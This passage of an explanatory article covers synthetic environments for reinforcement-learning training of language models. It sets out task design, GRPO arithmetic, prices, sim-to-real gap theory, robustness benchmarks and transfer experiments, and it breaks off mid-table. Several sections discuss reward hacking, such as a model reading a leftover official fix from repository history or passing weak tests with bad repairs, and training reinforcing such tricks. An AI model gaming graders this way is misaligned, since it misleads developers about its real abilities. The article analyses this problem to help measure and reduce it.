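# Synthetic environments in the reinforcement-learning training of language models, and whether the gains measured in them are real

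## What synthetic training environments are and why laboratories use them

A synthetic environment is an artificial setting in which a language model can act and receive the results of its actions. It may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a code repository with a known bug, or an invented company with mailboxes and accounts. Developers give the model an assignment in this setting, score its attempt, and then use reinforcement learning (RL) to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. When an automatic check of the outcome supplies the score, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

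The current wave began with OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended this training to office work, finance, law and customer support. The fullest account of the resulting industry is Barber and Denain's early 2026 article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, large laboratories and "neolabs" (younger developers such as Cursor), nine in calls and nine in writing. The respondents are anonymous and many sell environments, so their answers are good evidence of how the industry works and what it charges, but weaker evidence of whether the environments do what buyers hope.

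The text for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, came from the internet. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that reinforcement learning has no comparable stock of tasks, so somebody has to make most of them from scratch. Training on real systems is rarely an option. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), lists cost, safety risks, data privacy and irreproducibility among the obstacles. Irreproducibility is a serious problem because the usual training methods compare many attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and nobody can reset a live accounting system after a bad payment. Some owners also keep agents out of their systems. Amazon, for example, has sued the search company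 Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

Language models' scores in synthetic environments tend to rise with training, and developers often test the trained models in similar environments. The higher scores may reflect a skill that carries over to real work, familiarity with the simulation, or a fault in the scoring. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

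### One task, from instruction to reward

A small open-source library for parsing dates might, for example, have rejected 29 February in leap years until its developers fixed the bug and added tests for it. An environment builder takes the version just before the fix and packs it into a container, an isolated bundle of operating system, code and tools that a computer can start, throw away and start again in the same state.

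The container is the environment. It determines which actions the model can take (opening files, editing them, running commands) and what those actions change. The task consists of an instruction, such as "valid leap-year dates raise an error; fix this", and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. Here the grader runs the developers' tests and checks that the ones that failed before the fix now pass and the others still pass. A rollout is one complete attempt. In one rollout the model might open the wrong file, run the tests, trace the error message to the right function, change two lines and stop. The grader returns a reward of 1, and the next attempt starts in a fresh copy of the container.

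Li and colleagues formalize the same arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to the state and action, and an observation function governs what the model sees. The term "partially observable" fits office and coding work well because the model never sees the whole state. It sees only the files it has opened and the messages its commands have printed, and it has to choose its next action from that history. Li and colleagues count the reward as part of the environment, but Barber and Denain treat the grader as part of the task, since one environment can be used for hundreds of tasks.

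A model can earn a reward of 1 in quite different ways. It may have repaired the function well, or it may have written a clumsy repair that happens to pass. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. If the builder forgot to remove the repository's later history from the container, the model may also have looked up the developers' own fix. Getting a high score without doing the work the task's author intended is called reward hacking. Interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that checking a task for it takes "many many iterations".

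Much office work has no test suite. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article on American vendors that sell environments to Chinese laboratories, uses the example of a developer who wants better slide decks. A vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good deck. A person or another language model then scores each attempt against the rubric. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis piece, says most graders are now rubrics of this sort. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and the model will learn whatever that weighting favours.

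### How scores change the model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn rewards into learning. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO dispenses with it and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

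Suppose the model makes eight rollouts on the leap-year task and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8], or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the failures. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too much in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

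Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model opened the wrong file before it found the bug, that useless step gets the same +1.73 as the two lines that fixed the bug. This undeserved credit averages out only over many rollouts, because the same step also appears in failed ones.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, despite the computer time used.

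When rewards are pass-or-fail and a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p). One success among 64 rollouts has an advantage of about +7.9. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces rare successes, which is what a developer wants when the model has stumbled on a new method, but it reinforces the one success just as strongly when that success was a trick that fooled the grader.

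This arithmetic is why builders spend so much effort on setting difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains a success only about 15% of the time, whereas a group of 64 contains one about 73% of the time. A task with a pass rate of zero may be hard or impossible, so one founder wanted a second annotator to solve such tasks blind before trusting them. Others described mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the model can begin to solve the hardest ones as it improves. The developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

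Calibrating tasks for difficulty can make them less realistic, which bears on whether the gains are real. Kan and colleagues argue that experts who must invent tasks hard enough for the best models end up with contrived ones. Their example comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test built around professional tasks. One item asks for a travel itinerary in a prompt of more than a thousand words. In real life, they say, the hard part would be collecting the details from emails, text messages and websites, but the prompt already includes them. A pass rate can't reveal this problem because it measures only how hard a task is for a given model, not whether anyone would ever ask for it.

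### Five kinds of environment

Li and colleagues divide environments into symbolic ones, in which explicit code determines what happens next, and neural ones, in which a trained model does. Five kinds within that division are worth separating because they differ in cost and in where they fail.

In a rule-generated world, a program uses rules and random numbers to produce settings such as mazes, logic puzzles and game levels. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a graphically rich example called SimWorld, a simulator that runs on a video-game engine and that its makers offer for both testing and training. Writing the generator takes engineering time, but producing another world then takes almost no further work. The grader can be exact because the program holds the full state. The weakness is that the rules contain the regularities their programmer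 thought of, and a model can learn those instead of the intended skill.

Environments built from code and a database suit customer service and back-office work. The builder writes functions such as "look up order" and "issue refund", fills a database with invented customers, and lets the model call the functions. The grader then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Kourabi and Patel describe a toolmaker, HUD, whose containers hold the software and, on top of it, a server that translates the model's calls into operations and returns the results. Most of the expense is the skilled labour needed to produce the functions, the records and the correct end states. Errors arise when a function accepts something the real system would refuse, the invented records are tidier than real ones, or the expected end state excludes another legitimate solution.

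A language model can also simulate the environment. It receives the agent's action and generates the result, such as the next web page, a tool's output or an irritated customer's reply. Nobody has to program the software, so a builder can cover new settings quickly. But every step of every rollout requires a call to this second model, so the added compute grows with the length of training. Li and colleagues see a trade-off between the engineering reliability of symbolic systems and the nearly unlimited range of neural ones. A simulating model may contradict what it wrote ten steps earlier or report success for a command that would have failed. Its simulated customers may also be more patient and articulate than real ones.

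Prices are clearest for clones of applications. Kourabi and Patel put a replica of a website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. The money pays for fidelity, which cheap clones often lack. A researcher at one laboratory complained that everyone has an AI hastily write a buggy website, and that this has produced many useless environments. A model trained in a buggy clone may learn to work around faults that the real product does not have. Even a good clone becomes outdated when the menus of the original product change.

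Each prepared code repository, like the leap-year example, takes little to set up but usually carries a single task. Builders can automate the preparation. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that started from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 30,000 repositories. Its pipeline kept changes that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and the pipeline then ran the tests before and after the human fix to confirm that the fix made them pass. About 21,000 tasks remained, under 5% of the original pull requests. Another project, SWE-smith, puts bugs into working code, for instance by flipping a condition or by having a model undo a past improvement. This yields far more tasks, but the bugs may be less like the ones programmers make. The tests are the weak point in both projects, since they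 can accept a wrong fix or reject a right one.

Builders increasingly combine these kinds of environment. Kourabi and Patel describe a coding environment joined to a Slack clone, so that a message can change the request halfway through the job. The most elaborate combinations simulate entire companies. The radio station WOWO, relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer created by the data company Turing. Its employees have salaries, personal lives and professional duties. Such simulated workplaces come with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip. The same report describes a legal simulation of a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

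A world of this sort can make a model search for scattered information, which the GDPval itinerary did not. But somebody invented its messy details. The staff of Cirrus Sleep regularly burn out and rarely take holidays, and the report raises the concern that models could learn these workplace norms along with the accounting.

### One environment, several uses

A developer can use the leap-year container to train a model, test one, or produce example data. To test a model, the developer runs the task and records the score without updating the model. To produce example data, the developer keeps successful rollouts, then trains a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the environment platform Prime Intellect, presents this versatility as a selling point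 and adds tuning prompts as another use.

Laboratories use these environments mainly for training. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Imitation is still useful in some cases, because SFT can learn from a single good rollout, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality and a grader that can tell them apart. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards SFT because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Data from one use can also support another. Kourabi and Patel report that logs from earlier runs in website clones are reused in "mid-training", a stage between general pre-training and the final tuning.

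The overlap between training environments and benchmarks makes scores hard to interpret. Kan and colleagues regard a good benchmark and a good training environment as roughly equivalent, and Prime Intellect has paid outside programmers to turn prominent benchmarks into environments. A vendor can have the same experts write training tasks and test tasks in the same style, with the same sort of grader. A model may then improve on a test because it has practised on similar questions, even if it has never seen the test questions themselves. A search for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data, would not detect this.

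### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain's respondents largely agreed that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently said that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, a vendor of coding environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so the computing wasted on a cheap task that doesn't improve the model can cost more than the task itself.

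Prices at the top of the coding market seem to have risen since. Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that frontier laboratories pay more than $5,000 for a single decent coding task. They also report that Mechanize pays its engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to finish one good task a week, which comes to roughly $8,000 per task in wages alone. A Chinese-language summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts (许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*) gives five-figure prices for high-quality software engineering tasks.

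The sellers have grown accordingly. Kan and colleagues put the annualised revenue of the three largest suppliers of expert-made data, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, at more than $1 billion each, and that of younger firms such as Fleet and Mechanize at around $100 million. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Fleet's fundraising, reported that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million to over $60 million in less than a year. Fleet calculates this by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, which gives a figure higher than the past year's actual revenue when sales are rising quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that American firms sell about $500 million of data to Chinese laboratories, including some environments.

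Investors were still funding companies that build synthetic environments in October 2026. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. The article also mentions that the training firm micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for the same purpose. Plato, which sells these simulations, says that it checks how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself, and that this stops agents from gaming the score.

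Estimates of total spending vary too widely to average. According to press reports from September 2025, cited by Barber and Denain, Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The SemiAnalysis discussion put the laboratories' data budgets for 2026 above $10 billion. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, relays Sean Cai's estimate of $10–15 billion per laboratory per year, but notes that Cai does not establish what it includes. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the vendors' revenues unless it includes a lot of in-house work. The larger figures all cover data of every kind, so spending on environments alone must be lower. Spending on environments is also small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

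In-house work is growing. Kan and colleagues report that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks and environments full-time in May 2026 and has begun to record its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements. They argue that recordings of people doing their jobs guarantee that a task resembles real work and show what state the software should be in when the work is complete. By comparison, Mercor logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly 4,800 people working full-time.

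Some developers have disclosed the scale of this training. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek drew 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and that the infrastructure behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environment instances at once. It is less clear how much this training improves the models. ChinaTalk reads the evidence from recent releases as conflicting: Mistral Large 4's major gains seem to come from reinforcement learning, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 gained more from supervised fine-tuning.

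### Three positions on what the training teaches

Optimists hold that practice in enough varied environments produces generally useful skills. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his review of 2025 that models trained on many kinds of verifiable task "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", as Barber and Denain quote him. Splitting a problem into steps and checking intermediate results are useful almost anywhere, so a model that learned these habits on code should also use them on a tax return. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further on a 2025 podcast, quoted by Kan and colleagues, saying that present algorithms would be enough to automate white-collar work given enough of the right kinds of data. His claim leaves open how general the learning is, because "the right kinds of data" might mean either a broad sample from which the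 model generalises or a separate set of tasks for every job.

Others think that training mostly fits models to tasks that resemble the tests. Karpathy makes this argument too, writing in the same review that he had lost trust in benchmarks because a benchmark is itself a verifiable environment and laboratories can build training environments that closely resemble it. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that developers take inspiration from the evaluations when they decide what to train on, which could help explain why models score so well but then fail at simple things in use. ChinaTalk describes the training as often specific to one domain, so that a model starts to work in Slack because its developer trained it in Slack. Mercor (2025), which sells a remedy for the problem, claims that reinforcement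 learning can saturate any evaluation and that academic benchmarks miss the outcomes customers care about.

The environments that laboratories buy don't show whether skills transfer from one environment to another. A developer would buy an environment for every application if it believed that skills don't transfer, but also if it believed that training on varied environments produces general skills.

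A third group expects transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training environments, to differ by domain and wants it measured. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities, while Barber and Denain consider the benefit of training on code already demonstrated. Li and colleagues, who treat the question most systematically, find that methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established, but that research on its diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting lags behind. They call for "environment scaling laws" and for measured relationships between the environments a model trains in and the capabilities it acquires. A developer would have to measure transfer separately for spreadsheets, code and customer service.

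## Theory: what a score in a simulation implies about the real world

To measure transfer, a developer has to compare a score in the simulation with a score in the real setting. Roboticists have studied this comparison for more than two decades, because a robot that learns to balance in a physics simulator must eventually do so in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model researchers are rediscovering the problem piece by piece and should adopt the roboticists' framework.

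The framework starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards, with the full state visible to the agent. Li and colleagues formalize environments with the same components but allow part of the state to be hidden. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which here is the language model itself. Training aims to maximise total reward, usually with later rewards discounted at each step by a factor γ slightly below 1.

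For a customer-service model, the state is the company's database plus the conversation so far. The actions are replies and calls to functions such as "issue refund". The transition is what the payment system does with the call, and the reward might be 1 if the right customer gets the right amount. A simulation of this job is a second decision process that resembles the real one to some degree.

### The gap and the gain

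Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

G = simulated score − real score

where both scores use the same measure. The real score is therefore the simulated score minus G. Writing this out for the model before and after training, and subtracting one line from the other, gives

real gain = simulated gain − (G after training − G before training)

Suppose training raises the refund model's simulated score from 40 to 70, while its score with real customers rises from 35 to 45. The gap between the two scores grows by 20 points, from 5 to 25. Subtracting that growth from the simulated gain of 30 points leaves the real gain of 10, so a third of the simulated improvement transferred.

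Whether the gain is real depends on how much the gap between the simulated and real scores grows, rather than on its size. If the simulated score rose from 40 to 70 and the real score from 10 to 40, the gap would stay at 30 and the whole gain would be real, even though the simulation was far too easy. The reverse case, where a small gap grows during training, is more worrying for a developer. A developer who runs an existing model in both settings and finds a gap of only 5 has learned how faithful the simulator is for that model. The trained model will behave differently, and may often enter parts of the simulation that the existing model never reached, where the simulator may be less faithful.

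### Four sources of the gap

A simulation can differ from reality in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds, and what earns a reward.

Language is a well-measured example of an observation gap. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, took single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call software tools correctly, and translated them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. The tools stayed in English, and a call counted as correct only if the function name and every value matched. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. Others did worse:

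| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-5 comes fourth of the five models in English and first in Chinese, so the English scores would have been a poor guide for a company with Chinese customers. In most of the extra errors in Chinese, the models understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a value such as a city name in Chinese characters, which an English-only tool cannot use. When Luo and colleagues translated the request but left those values in English, several models made far fewer errors, and some matched or beat their English results. In Igbo, fewer errors came from copied values, and a larger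 share came from misunderstanding the request.

Whether a Chinese value is an error depends on the tool. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses the opposite convention, counting a value as consistent if it is in the user's language. A model that learned one convention in training would fail where the other applied.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic numbers for the other three sources. It tested 21 models on 199 tool-use tasks, which it disturbed in 22 ways, each based on a documented fault or published finding. Typos and paraphrases, which make up its observation category, lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

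An action gap arises when the simulated company has one refund function and the real company has two with the same name, from different suppliers. Adding such decoys lowered most models' scores by 10 to 20 points.

A transition gap arises when the simulated payment system always responds and the real one sometimes times out. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call return an error and gave credit if the model then recovered. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. In one small model they examined closely, 53% of the failures were wrong calls, typically to the same tool with slightly altered arguments. In nearly all the rest, the model wrote some text and made no second call. The test injects an error into every task, so the drop does not predict how much accuracy would fall in deployment. If a real service failed on 1% of first calls, a 30-point loss on those calls would lower the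 overall score by 0.3 points.

The reward gap is the difference between what the simulation rewards and what the user wants. A simulated refund task may reward only the correct amount, while the company also cares how long the model took and how much it spent. Zhou and colleagues approximate this gap by giving tools misleading names and advertised costs and response times. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost. Accuracy fell by about 40 points, the largest drop of the four. These changes alter text the model reads, so they could equally count as observation gaps. A faulty grader, such as a test suite that accepts a bad repair, is a clearer example of a reward gap.

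### Why optimising against a simulator widens the gap

Suppose a model can learn either of two strategies, each worth 50 points in reality. The simulator scores each one 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability and independently of the other. These errors are unbiased, so for a strategy chosen in advance, the expected gap between the simulated score and the real value is zero. But training keeps whichever strategy scores higher in the simulator. That strategy scores 60 if at least one of the two is overrated, which happens three times in four, and 40 otherwise. Its average score is therefore 55, while its real value is still 50. With ten strategies to choose from, the average is almost 60. Searching over more strategies widens the gap even though the simulator is no less accurate.

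Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this simulation optimisation bias. Their simulator has uncertain parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and training uses n random draws of them. The bias is

E[max over policies of the average score on n draws] − max over policies of E[score] ≥ 0

where E means the average over random draws. The first term lets the optimiser pick a fresh policy to suit each set of draws, and the second makes it commit to one policy for all of them. Picking afresh can never give a lower average, which is Jensen's inequality applied to a maximum. The optimiser therefore overestimates its own result on average, even when the errors in the simulator have no systematic direction.

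In a coding environment, for example, the builder of the leap-year task might leave the repository's later history in the container. If an untrained model looks up the official fix there in one rollout out of 64, the flaw adds about 1.6 points to its score. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, and if training makes this lookup a habit, the same flaw can add tens of points. The model would gain none of these points in a repository that didn't contain the answer.

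When the simulator is itself a trained model, another problem arises because the policy moves away from the data the simulator was trained on. *Learning Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations* (2022) describes policies that look good under a learned model of a robot's movement but could do badly in the environment that model imitates. Its remedy is to run each new policy in that environment, retrain the model on the results, and repeat. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, calls the same failure "hallucination drift", in which the agent explores states missing from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real system.

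None of this proves that the gap grows at every step of training, or that training in a simulator is worse than training on the real system. The same survey cites a case in which models trained on simulated office software beat models trained on the real software, possibly because the simulated feedback was more consistent.

### Domain randomisation

The standard defence in robotics is to train in many versions of the simulator. For example, the developer draws a new friction coefficient for each run instead of using one estimate, so a trick that works only at one value no longer scores well. In the two-strategy example, averaging each strategy's score over two independently flawed simulators cuts the expected overestimate from 5 points to 3.75. Muratore and colleagues prove more generally that the overestimate does not increase, on average, as the number of draws grows. They use an estimate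 of the remaining gap to decide when to stop training, and report that policies trained this way balanced a ball and a pendulum on real equipment without further training.

Their guarantee assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Randomising friction, for example, does not prepare a policy for a motor that overheats if no version of the simulator includes heat.

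Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They kept an existing reinforcement-learning recipe but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with examples disturbed by typos, decoy tools and misleading descriptions. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed at about 64%. After this training, misleading tool information lowered accuracy by 33.1 points instead of 45.0, and runtime errors lowered it by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, although the training had included no runtime errors. Decoys with the right tool's name lowered accuracy as much as before.

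The improvement on runtime errors seems to come from persistence. Total failures fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model gave up fell from 380 to about 240, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460, so some of the new retries were mistakes. Another test separated general robustness from practice on the tested fault. Training on typos and decoys alone raised accuracy under misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. In this test, which used one small model on single-turn tasks, a bit over a third of the benefit therefore came without direct practice on the fault.

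Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomisation for language-model agents in general, but some roboticists have become less enthusiastic about it. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), excessive randomisation makes policies overly conservative, and the practice has given way to more careful measurement of the real machine. For the refund model, this would mean logging how often the payment system fails, and in what ways, before deciding what to randomise. A model trained where half of all calls fail might learn to check everything twice, which is a poor strategy if real failures are rare.

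Training can also include real experience. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) studies how to combine plentiful biased data from a simulator with scarce real data, and warns that simply mixing the two fails when the bias is severe.

### DreamGym's guarantee

DreamGym is a system from Meta in which a language model plays the environment, predicting both the result of each action and the reward. Its makers, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves in the real environment after an update in the synthetic one. In their Appendix B.1 the bound has the form

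real gain ≥ A − B − C

A is the gain that the synthetic environment predicts for the update. The two penalties are

B = 4γ·V_max·δ / (1 − γ)²

C = 2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ·R_max·ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and V_max is R_max / (1 − γ). δ limits how far the update may move the policy in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. ε_R is the largest error in the simulated reward over all states and actions. ε_P is the largest error in the simulated transitions, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem assumes that the real and synthetic environments share the same states and actions.

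The proof starts from the identity in the refund example and shows that the gap of any policy, trained or untrained, is at most half of C, so the gap can grow by at most C. Penalty B is needed because prediction A holds only close to the old policy. A developer who measures the simulated gain after training can drop B and conclude, for a whole training run, that the real gain is at least the measured simulated gain minus C.

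If the simulated gain exceeds C, the sum of the penalties, the real policy has improved. If it doesn't, the theorem guarantees nothing, though the real gain may still be large. This condition is demanding. For tasks of around ten steps, with γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 for success, C is 20ε_R + 360ε_P. Suppose the grader is perfect and the simulated score rises by 30 points, generously counted as 0.3 in total reward. The guarantee is positive only if ε_P is below about 0.0008. Because the total reward on such a task is at most 1, the same proof can yield a limit ten times looser, but that is still under 1%. With γ = 0.99, suited to tasks of around a hundred steps, the original bound requires ε_P below about 8 in a million.

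These are limits on the worst error anywhere. If the real software and the simulator are both deterministic, the total variation distance is 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so one wrong response to one action makes ε_P equal to 1. One exploitable hole in the grader likewise makes ε_R equal to 1, and C is then at least 20, even though no policy can earn more than 1. A bound based on average error would be easier to satisfy but would prove less, because optimisation steers the model towards the cases where the error is large.

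For a frontier model, nobody can check these conditions in full. The states of a coding or office environment include whole file systems and long histories, and sampling them can reveal errors but can't show that the largest error is small. The limit on policy change must also hold in every state, but the usual training methods impose it only as a soft penalty. The assumption of shared states fails less obviously. DreamGym works with simplified text, such as a clean list of products instead of a web page's code, and Chen and colleagues compare the two environments after translating the real one into that form. The theorem therefore doesn't cover failures caused by something the translation removes.

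Chen and colleagues state that both errors "can be made very small" with little training data. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study gave seven leading language models the full state of a simulated system, an action and the source code of the tool involved, then asked for the tool's response and the new state. When the action changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got the complete new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. The predicted response was often correct even when the state was wrong, and in those cases an agent in training would have had no sign of the error. For four of the models, the response was exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where at least three things should have changed and the predicted state was wrong.

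That test is harsh because it requires every field to match, including timestamps that no model could predict. Its main results also come from models with extended reasoning switched off. DreamGym's simulator is specially trained and tracks a simpler state, so the figures do not measure its errors, but they are a reason not to assume without evidence that its worst-case errors are very small. DreamGym's experiments provide better support because they also ran the trained agents in environments outside the simulator.

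### Unknown sizes and missing real scores

The four-part breakdown can help a developer find where a gap arises, but it does not predict the gap's size. Among changes to observations, typos and paraphrases lowered scores by less than 5 points, while translations into Chinese lowered them by 15 to 41 points. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that the main weakness across seven models was to disturbances in what tools return, which it also classes as observation. The "observation" label covers different faults in each study, and no theorem ranks them.

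These studies also don't quite measure G. Each compares a clean test with a disturbed one, and both are artificial. The disturbed test may be closer to real use, but measuring the true gap requires a score from real use on the same measure. Researchers can get that score for simulated customers by replacing them with real people, but they can't get one for an invented pillow company, because it has no real office where the model could repeat its tasks.

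Even when both scores exist, the formula may not reveal a fault they share. If a weak test suite passes bad repairs in the training container, and the developer uses the same suite to judge repairs in a live repository, both scores rise together, so G stays small and the gain looks real.

Where real trials are possible but expensive, a modest number can correct a simulator's bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with a simulated trial of the same task, estimates the average difference, and uses it to adjust a much larger set of simulated results. Robotics studies often run only 20 to 40 real trials. For the refund model, 30 pairs might show that the simulator overstates success by 25 points, which would lower the simulated score from 70 to 45. But that correction is uncertain by about 15 points either way, even if the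 model never fails a task in simulation that it would complete in reality. The real score would lie between 30 and 60, a range that includes the model's score of 35 before training. About 500 pairs would narrow the margin to 4 points.

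## Experiments that train in synthetic environments and test on real material

A developer can measure the real gain by running the same test outside the synthetic environment before and after training, without knowing the size of the sim-to-real gap. To learn what the synthetic environment contributed, the developer also needs to train a second copy of the model by the same method on the same amount of real data, as a control. Several groups ran before-and-after tests like this in 2025 and 2026, but fewer included the control.

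### Learning to search in a world of invented people

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained models to answer questions by searching an encyclopaedia about people who don't exist. A program invents 1,000 people in 100 family trees, gives them friends, jobs, hobbies and birth dates, and writes an article about each from a template. A grammar then generates questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven of these steps, or "hops". Each question comes with a query in the logic-programming language Prolog that computes every correct answer. No person or language model helps produce the questions, so extra questions cost almost nothing and the answer key is exact.

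The model starts with only the question. It sends a search query, receives the three closest articles, and can search again before it answers. For the question about Alice, it has to find her article, read her parents' names, and look up their friends and then the friends' sisters. The reward is an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

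Kabra and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO on about 55,000 questions, each used once, and repeated every run with a second random seed. They then tested the models on six sets of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue draw on Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. FRAMES uses articles from June 2023 and needs between two and 15 hops. SynthWorlds-RM uses facts recorded in January 2025, and SynthWorlds-SM asks the same questions with invented names in place of the real ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, before and after training:

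| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 → 60.9 | 44.2 → 64.1 | 16.8 → 55.8 | 36.1 → 47.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 → 56.4 | 29.1 → 66.7 | 11.5 → 37.5 | 21.8 → 42.3 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 → 39.4 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 17.9 → 27.2 |
| SynthWorlds-RM | 17.7 → 34.6 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 17.3 → 26.7 |
| SynthWorlds-SM | 9.9 → 34.2 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 10.3 → 18.3 |
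| FRAMES | 12.6 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

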